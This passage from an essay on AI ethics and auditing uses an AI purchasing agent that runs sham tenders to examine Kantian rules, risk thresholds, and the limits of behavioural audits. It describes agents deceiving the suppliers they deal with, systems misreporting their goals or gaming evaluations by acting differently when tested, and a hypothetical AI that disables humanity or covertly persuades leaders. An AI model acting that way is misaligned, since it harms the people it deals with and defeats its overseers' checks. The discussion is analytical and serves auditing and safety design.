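### What behaviour can reveal

A developer who has trained a system in one of these ways will want to check what it learned. Bellot and colleagues examine how well an observer who has watched an agent can predict what it would do after an intervention. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its own choices in the setting where the observer watches it.

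They prove exactly when the observer can exclude a choice b. With utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out any extra information the agent has when it chooses, the condition is that some other choice a satisfies

E[U × Z | a] > E[U × Z | b] + 1 − P(Z = 1 | b).

Here Z is 1 when the event that the intervention would bring about happens anyway, and 0 otherwise. When Z is 0, the observer has no relevant evidence, so the condition uses the worst case for a and the best case for b.

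The guarantee test asks whether the purchasing agent would still request a bid from Bea if one were certain to arrive. Suppose an auditor may only watch. Asking (choice b) nearly always brings a bid and a discount, which is worth 9. Staying silent (choice a) is worth 10 if Bea happens to send an unsolicited bid, because the agent gets the discount for nothing. The worst possible result is to ask and get no discount, which is worth −1. On a scale where −1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, asking is worth about 10/11. If Bea sends unsolicited bids in a share q of the cases in which the agent stays silent, the condition becomes

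q > 10/11, or about 0.91.

Unless Bea already sends bids unprompted more than 91% of the time, the auditor cannot predict that a guaranteed bid would stop the agent from asking. If she bids only on request, q, the rate at which she sends unprompted bids, is 0, and the auditor could not make that prediction even after watching the agent for years. A penalty on results cannot detect use for the same reason.

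Prediction is easier if the observer sees the agent in several experimental settings, because this narrows the range of models the agent might have. But if the agent learns that some part of its environment has changed and not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice, however much behaviour they have recorded. The same is true if the agent pursues a substitute for the utility that the observer measures, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

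An agent's beliefs about fairness are even harder to recover. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, in the agent's view, if the agent believes that its utility would be the same had the person belonged to another group. They prove that any record of behaviour is consistent with an agent that believes all its decisions are fair in this sense. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the loans a lender's software makes whether the software believes it is discriminating.

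These limits apply to an observer who sees only a system's choices and their results. Interventions, knowledge of the causal graph or a way of reading the system's internal model can supply information that behaviour doesn't reveal. The limits also make it risky to conclude that training has succeeded just because a system has stopped running shams.

### Whether trained principles carry over

Evidence about whether training generalizes is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training one to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test that used fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a very different task. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped as training material, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should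 act and why. Training directly on situations like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts.

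Together these findings suggest that training a system on a thousand examples of sham tenders might teach it to avoid little besides sham tenders. Examples that include an explanation of why the sham wrongs Bea may transfer better to cases that don't involve bidding. But a drop in misbehaviour would not show that the system had learned to object to using others merely as means. A system that had learned to avoid harm in general would show the same drop, and it might also refuse to place a bulk order that delays someone's delivery.

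### Examples that would separate use from its substitutes

In ordinary life, using people wrongfully tends to go with harming them, deceiving them and breaking the law. A learner that sees only typical cases can rely on any of these. To teach the distinction itself, a developer would have to include pairs of cases that are alike except in one respect:

| Pair of cases | What changes | Correct label |
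|---|---|---|
| The supplier reacts to Bea's bid, or to the request alone | Whether her bid helps the agent | Use, then no use |
| The agent shows Bea's bid to the supplier, or gets her truck booking cancelled | Whether she is a tool or an obstacle | Use, then no use |
| Sham tender, with or without a refund | Whether she loses money | Merely as a means in both |
| Tender in which the agent may show her bid to the supplier, with or without telling her | Whether she consents to that use | Permissible use, then merely as a means |
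| Sham request by automated email, or by a pushy telephone call | How forceful the contact is | Merely as a means in both |

The last pair uses a commercial analogue of personal force. A learner that had acquired an aversion to forceful contact would get that pair wrong. So would a learner that reacted to the word "means", if the developer kept that word out of every case.

A learner cannot distinguish the first pair by results alone. It needs either a description that includes why the supplier cut its price or trials in which someone supplies or withholds the bid. A company's transaction records would contain neither.

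Majority votes would be a poor source for the labels, as the loop shows. The developer could instead compute the labels from causal models with the guarantee and disappearance tests, and use the disclosure test to help decide which uses are wrongful. The developer would have to do much of the work that learning was supposed to avoid, but only for the training cases. A system that learned the distinction properly could apply it to situations that nobody had modelled.

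To find out whether a system has learned the distinction, the developer should leave all examples of one kind of use, such as threats, out of training and then test the system on them. The test should also give the system a goal and an opportunity to use someone to reach it, because a system that labels cases correctly may still act wrongly. An agent trained on tenders would pass if it declined to blackmail a supplier but still placed a bulk order that delayed Bea's delivery.

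## Uncertainty, exceptions and evasion

Even a system that recognized every wrongful use would need a procedure for cases where a forbidden plan offers an enormous benefit or where it is unclear whether a plan breaks the rule.

### How strict the rule should be

Suppose a plan uses n people merely as means and brings a benefit of B, measured in lives saved. A designer could choose among these rules:

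| Rule | The agent may carry out the plan if |
|---|---|
| Absolute ban | n = 0 |
| Ban with a threshold T | n = 0 or B > T |
| Weight W for each person used | B > W × n |

Kant's prohibition is absolute. According to Cook (2017), perhaps the most common criticism of absolute rules is that they forbid violations even when nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. If an agent can save a million people only by killing one, the prohibition requires the agent to let the million die. Some philosophers accept this. Others hold "moderate" views, on which a large enough benefit can justify a violation.

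The threshold and the weight are both moderate rules, but they can require different choices. Let the threshold T be 900,000 lives and the weight W be 400,000 lives per killing. One plan saves 1,000,000 people by killing one, and another saves 1,000,005 by killing two. Above the threshold the agent just counts lives, so it kills two. With the weight, the first plan scores 1,000,000 − 400,000 = 600,000 and the second scores 1,000,005 − 800,000 = 200,005, so the agent kills only one.

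Moderate rules are more dangerous in a machine, because the machine itself estimates B. A purchasing agent will almost certainly never really have the chance to save a million people with a sham tender. If it calculates that it does, it has probably made a mistake or been tricked by someone who wants the sham. A designer who rejects absolute bans in ethics could therefore still sensibly build one into a purchasing agent.

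### Small risks that add up

An absolute ban is hard to apply when an agent is uncertain whether an act would violate it. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to show Bea's bid to its supplier. According to its records, she agreed to this, but there is a small chance that the records are wrong. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers three ways for an absolute ban to treat such a chance. If the ban applies to any chance of a violation, the agent can do almost nothing, since nearly every act might violate some duty. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. The third option is a threshold, such as a 1% chance of a violation, above which the ban applies whatever the benefit.

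Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such a limit leads to contradictory advice. In their example, two skiers are coming down different slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory lets you kill someone who is endangering others on purpose, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is doing so innocently. Suppose each skier has a 0.6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the limit is 1%. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

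1 − 0.994² ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%,

so you may not shoot both. This is odd, because neither shot makes the other any riskier. Jackson and Smith add that a good enough marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, which seems to be a single act with a risk of 1.2%.

The purchasing agent has the same problem if it holds bids from Bea and Carl and each record of consent has a 0.6% chance of being wrong. It is allowed to send the supplier the bids in two separate emails but not in one.

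Making the rule about intentions does not remove the uncertainty, even though an agent may know its own plans for certain. Huemer gives the example of a terror bomber who says that he never intended to harm *innocent* people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. This excuse should fail, so the rule must cover people who are probably innocent, and someone has to say how probable their innocence must be. The purchasing agent could make the same excuse, because it needs Bea's bid but does not need her to withhold consent. Kleingeld's account also leaves open how sure an agent must be that it has someone's consent.

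Another response is to apply the limit to the combined risk of everything the agent does. If each tender carries a 0.001% chance of a violation, the total passes 1% after about a thousand tenders, and the agent would then have to stop permanently. Huemer applies this to courts, where a juror who had already taken a small risk of convicting an innocent person would need stronger evidence in the next trial. With software, it would also be unclear whether all copies of a program shared one limit.

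A limit on the risk to each *person* would let the agent show both bids, because Bea and Carl each face a risk of 0.6%, but it can also permit far more harm than it forbids. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by destroying one of ten cities, which a computer picks at random. Each city has a million innocent residents. A 10% limit forbids the shot but permits the soldier to destroy a city, because no resident's risk exceeds 10%.

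Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, proposes judging each choice separately, never in combination. He counts shooting the two skiers with one bullet as two choices, because you could have shot either skier alone. But if the only available shot would hit both, you have one choice, and its risk is over the limit. Tarsney admits it is very counterintuitive that the verdict depends on whether you could have shot them separately. This dependence would be especially awkward in software, where a programmer might combine a thousand decisions into one step to save time.

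He also tries to explain where the limit comes from. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather watch a game. Keeping a promise is worth +∞ and breaking one −∞. If you made no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. When the chance that you promised is 50% or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so going to the game is hard to justify. At 49%, the game is more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, so this argument no longer rules it out. A limit of 50% is far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. Tarsney treats it as a minimum, which other principles could make stricter.

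Infinite values also cause trouble in the usual formula for expected utility. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor with three drugs, each of which would cure a dying patient but might instead kill him. The chances that the drugs kill him are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If a death is worth −∞, all three drugs have an expected utility of −∞, and the formula gives the doctor no reason to choose the safest.

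Smith's solution gives each outcome several separate utilities and lets the agent ignore negligible risks, which he identifies by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than by its probability. He defends this approach against three objections in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) instead gives outcomes a "duty value". The agent rules out actions whose expected duty value is too low, then picks the best of the rest. A designer using this method would still have to decide whether to filter single actions or whole policies.

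Huemer's own solution is to replace the ban with a weight. If a certain violation counts W against a plan, a violation with probability p counts p × W. Suppose showing each bid is worth 9 and W is 1,000:

| Rule | One bid | Both bids, separate emails | Both bids, one email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at any risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban only when certain | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
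| 1% limit for each act | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 1% limit for all acts together | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 1% limit for each person | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Weight of 1,000 | 9 − 6 = 3, permitted | 18 − 12 = 6, permitted | 18 − 12 = 6, permitted |

With the weight, the agent treats risks consistently, but it would then commit a violation that is certain to occur for any benefit above 1,000. Tarsney gives an argument that makes this hard to avoid. It seems permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people. If so, a thousand people may each do this on separate occasions. One person may then do it a thousand times, or a thousand times at once by pressing a single button. That would kill ten innocent people on average and save 10,000. It is then hard to explain why the same person may not kill exactly ten innocent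 people, whose names she knows, to save 10,000. Anyone who believes in absolute bans has to reject one of these steps. Tarsney thinks the least bad option is to reject the step from making many choices with one movement to making a single choice.

### Preventing other people's violations

Kant's prohibition limits the agent's own acts and does not require it to minimize everyone's violations. Suppose the purchasing agent learns that five other buyers are about to run sham tenders, and that running one itself would trigger an investigation and stop them. It is still not allowed to run one. *Duty and Doubt* gives everyday examples of the same attitude. You may not neglect your own children so that more children elsewhere receive loving care, or break a promise so that other people keep theirs.

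Samuel Scheffler drew attention to the *paradox of deontology*. If violations are so bad, it seems irrational to forbid an act that would reduce their number. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, reports that the most popular answer is to make the rule *agent-relative*, so that it gives each agent a reason to avoid committing violations itself and makes no claim about how the world as a whole should be. Chappell objects that people who take a restriction seriously should also prefer that fewer people break it.

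A defender can share that preference and still hold that agents may pursue it only by permissible means. Kantians can add that the agent may not protect the other five by using the firm it would deceive. If it could, agents could use anyone whenever doing so reduced the total.

It is less clear what a constraint implies about an agent's own future conduct. Tarsney thinks that you should not lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. Other philosophers accept a duty to commit a few violations when that is the only way to avoid committing more. Tarsney's view seems safer for a machine, because a system that broke its rule whenever it predicted that doing so would reduce its later breaches would be easy to manipulate. Anyone could get it to run one sham by setting up a situation in which it would otherwise run five.

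### Whether a rule-following AI would be safe

D'Alessandro argues that an AI governed by standard forms of deontology need not be especially safe. By "safe" he means that it does not unduly harm or endanger people, and he concentrates on extreme harms such as human extinction. His main target is moderate deontology, which treats the reasons against harming people as much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. He thinks it supports this argument:

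1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming someone, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting them.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a life to the person who lives it are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

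If harms count ten times as much as benefits, for example, a life with 5 units of benefit and 1 of harm has a total value of 5 − 10 = −5.

A system that accepted this conclusion might refuse to help people have children. D'Alessandro describes two possibilities that are more dangerous. If the system expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, for example by settling other galaxies, it might disable humanity now to avoid committing this larger wrong. Or it might persuade people to stop having children, for which it would only need to convince a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce the rest.

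He finds different problems in other kinds of deontology. *Contractualism* judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Nobody can consent to being born, which gives contractualists their own argument against having children. A system certain of its principles could also dismiss human objections to extinction as unreasonable. On *non-aggregative* views, many deaths are not a greater harm than one. Some supporters of these views would settle conflicts by a lottery weighted by the number of people on each side. If the choice were between extinction and losing half the population, such a lottery would result in extinction one time in three.

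*Libertarian* deontology is the closest of these to the prohibition on using people, because it forbids using anyone without their consent. D'Alessandro thinks it may avoid some of these problems, since creating a child need not involve using the child. But he doubts it could stop someone from buying up a vital resource or engineering a deadly virus in a garage without weakening the property rights it is meant to protect.

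A designer could add absolute safety rules, such as "never kill people", to whichever moral theory the system follows. D'Alessandro replies that these rules would face the problem of risk. A limit on risk also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. If a system has to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, choosing the thousand deaths is crucial. And if the moral theory required something that the safety rules forbade, it is unclear what the system would do.

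Parts of this argument have good replies. D'Alessandro himself accepts Unruh's reply to a related argument, the *paralysis argument*. The paralysis argument is that almost everything we do slightly changes which people are later conceived, so we help cause all the harms in their lives, and it seems we should do as little as possible. Unruh replies that when an act does not increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

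To disable humanity to prevent its own future wrongs, a system would also have to be willing to commit violations now to avoid more later, which Tarsney's view of constraints would forbid. Covertly persuading the leaders would fail the disclosure test if they would have acted differently had they known the system's policy, but open persuasion might pass.

Kant's prohibition has a simpler safety problem. A system that killed everyone to stop them from interfering would not violate it, because the system would not be using those people, who would only be obstacles to its plan. The prohibition would rule out deceiving or blackmailing people to gain power, but a designer would need separate rules against killing people and taking control from them. D'Alessandro thinks safety should come first when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, though he does not conclude that giving machines moral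 rules is pointless.

### Passing a check without complying

Any of these rules can fail in practice if the people under inspection supply the evidence. A designer can add a benefit for Bea to the list of goals or leave her out of the model, and a system can misreport what it is trying to do. An outside auditor should therefore not rely on either of them. To check the purchasing agent, the auditor could

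- run the guarantee test by planting a bid from Bea in the agent's files
- run the disappearance test by removing her firm from a simulated market
- run the disclosure test by telling past bidders what the agent's policy was and asking whether they would still have taken part
- record the effect on Bea under a different variable and see whether the verdict changes.

If the last test changes the verdict, the verdict depends on how someone described the case. An auditor could also have a second team build the causal model without seeing the company's version.

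Ordinary business records can expose some shams too. Suppose the agent tells outside firms that together they have a one in three chance of winning each contract, but none of them wins any of the next 20. If the agent's statement were true, the chance of this would be (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. The record is strong evidence that the agent's invitations were misleading, though it does not show that the agent wanted the bids as leverage.

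Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a general measure, the *Functional Intentionality Test*. Evaluators give a system from 0 to 4 points for each of five features of its behaviour:

- purpose: pursuing a stable objective
- foresight: anticipating consequences
- volition: starting actions without a specific instruction
- temporal commitment: sticking to plans over time and through interruptions
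- coherence: choosing means that fit its ends.

The overall score is the average, which places the system on one of five levels. In their example, a system that drafts commercial contracts scores about 3.0, the second-highest level, so they suggest that a lawyer approve each contract's key clauses.

The test measures how much a system behaves as if it had intentions, but it doesn't identify those intentions. A purchasing agent could plan sham and honest tenders with equal foresight and persistence and get the same score for both. The score could still help a regulator decide which systems need closer inspection. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test and that systems could game it by behaving differently during evaluation.

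They also suggest that developers could lower a system's level by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans. This might make the system easier to supervise, but it would not necessarily help the people it deals with. If the purchasing agent forgot after each tender that it never buys from Bea, its score for temporal commitment might fall, but Bea would still lose 3 every time she bid.

### Legal standards that do without intent

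The law often has to deal with harm without knowing what anyone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that companies could escape liability because their software has no intentions. They propose objective standards of conduct for AI systems and for the people and companies that use them. Under such a standard, Bea could argue that a reasonable buyer does not invite bids for a contract that does not exist, and she would not have to prove what the purchasing agent intended.

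Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, keeps intention as a basis for liability but looks for it in people. Hilbert would divide liability among those who chose what the system would optimize, how to train it and where to deploy it, those who gave it instructions, and those responsible for monitoring it afterwards. Each person's share would depend on how specific their intentions were and how far they could foresee the harm. In Bea's case, a court might look at the manager who told the agent to get a discount however it could, and at staff who ignored complaints from earlier bidders. Hilbert notes that existing law does not fully solve the problem of proving fault inside an opaque model. An auditor's experiments could supply some of the missing evidence.

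The European Union's AI Act also reduces the need to prove intent. Article 5 bans AI systems that use certain subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Intent remains relevant because the article refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques.

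Asking whether someone would otherwise have made the same decision resembles the disclosure test, and the sham tender would fail it. But Article 5 probably would not apply, because a loss of 3 is hardly significant harm, and refunding Bea would remove even that loss. The article is therefore much narrower than Kant's prohibition.

The requirement of significant harm also makes gradual manipulation hard to address. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers therapy chatbots that reinforce a user's distress over months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations. The Act covers cumulative harm, but Krook doubts it will prevent harm of this kind. Telling users they are talking to a machine may not help either, since some evidence suggests that such labels increase their trust in it.

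Another problem with looking only at effects is that it treats an accident like a plan. Suppose the purchasing agent invites bids in good faith, unaware that the company has already cancelled the contract. Bea loses 3, just as she would in a sham tender. The difference may not matter when deciding whether to compensate her, but it matters to a regulator deciding whether the agent should stay in service. The company can prevent the accident by keeping the agent's records up to date, whereas an agent that runs sham tenders to get discounts will probably run more.
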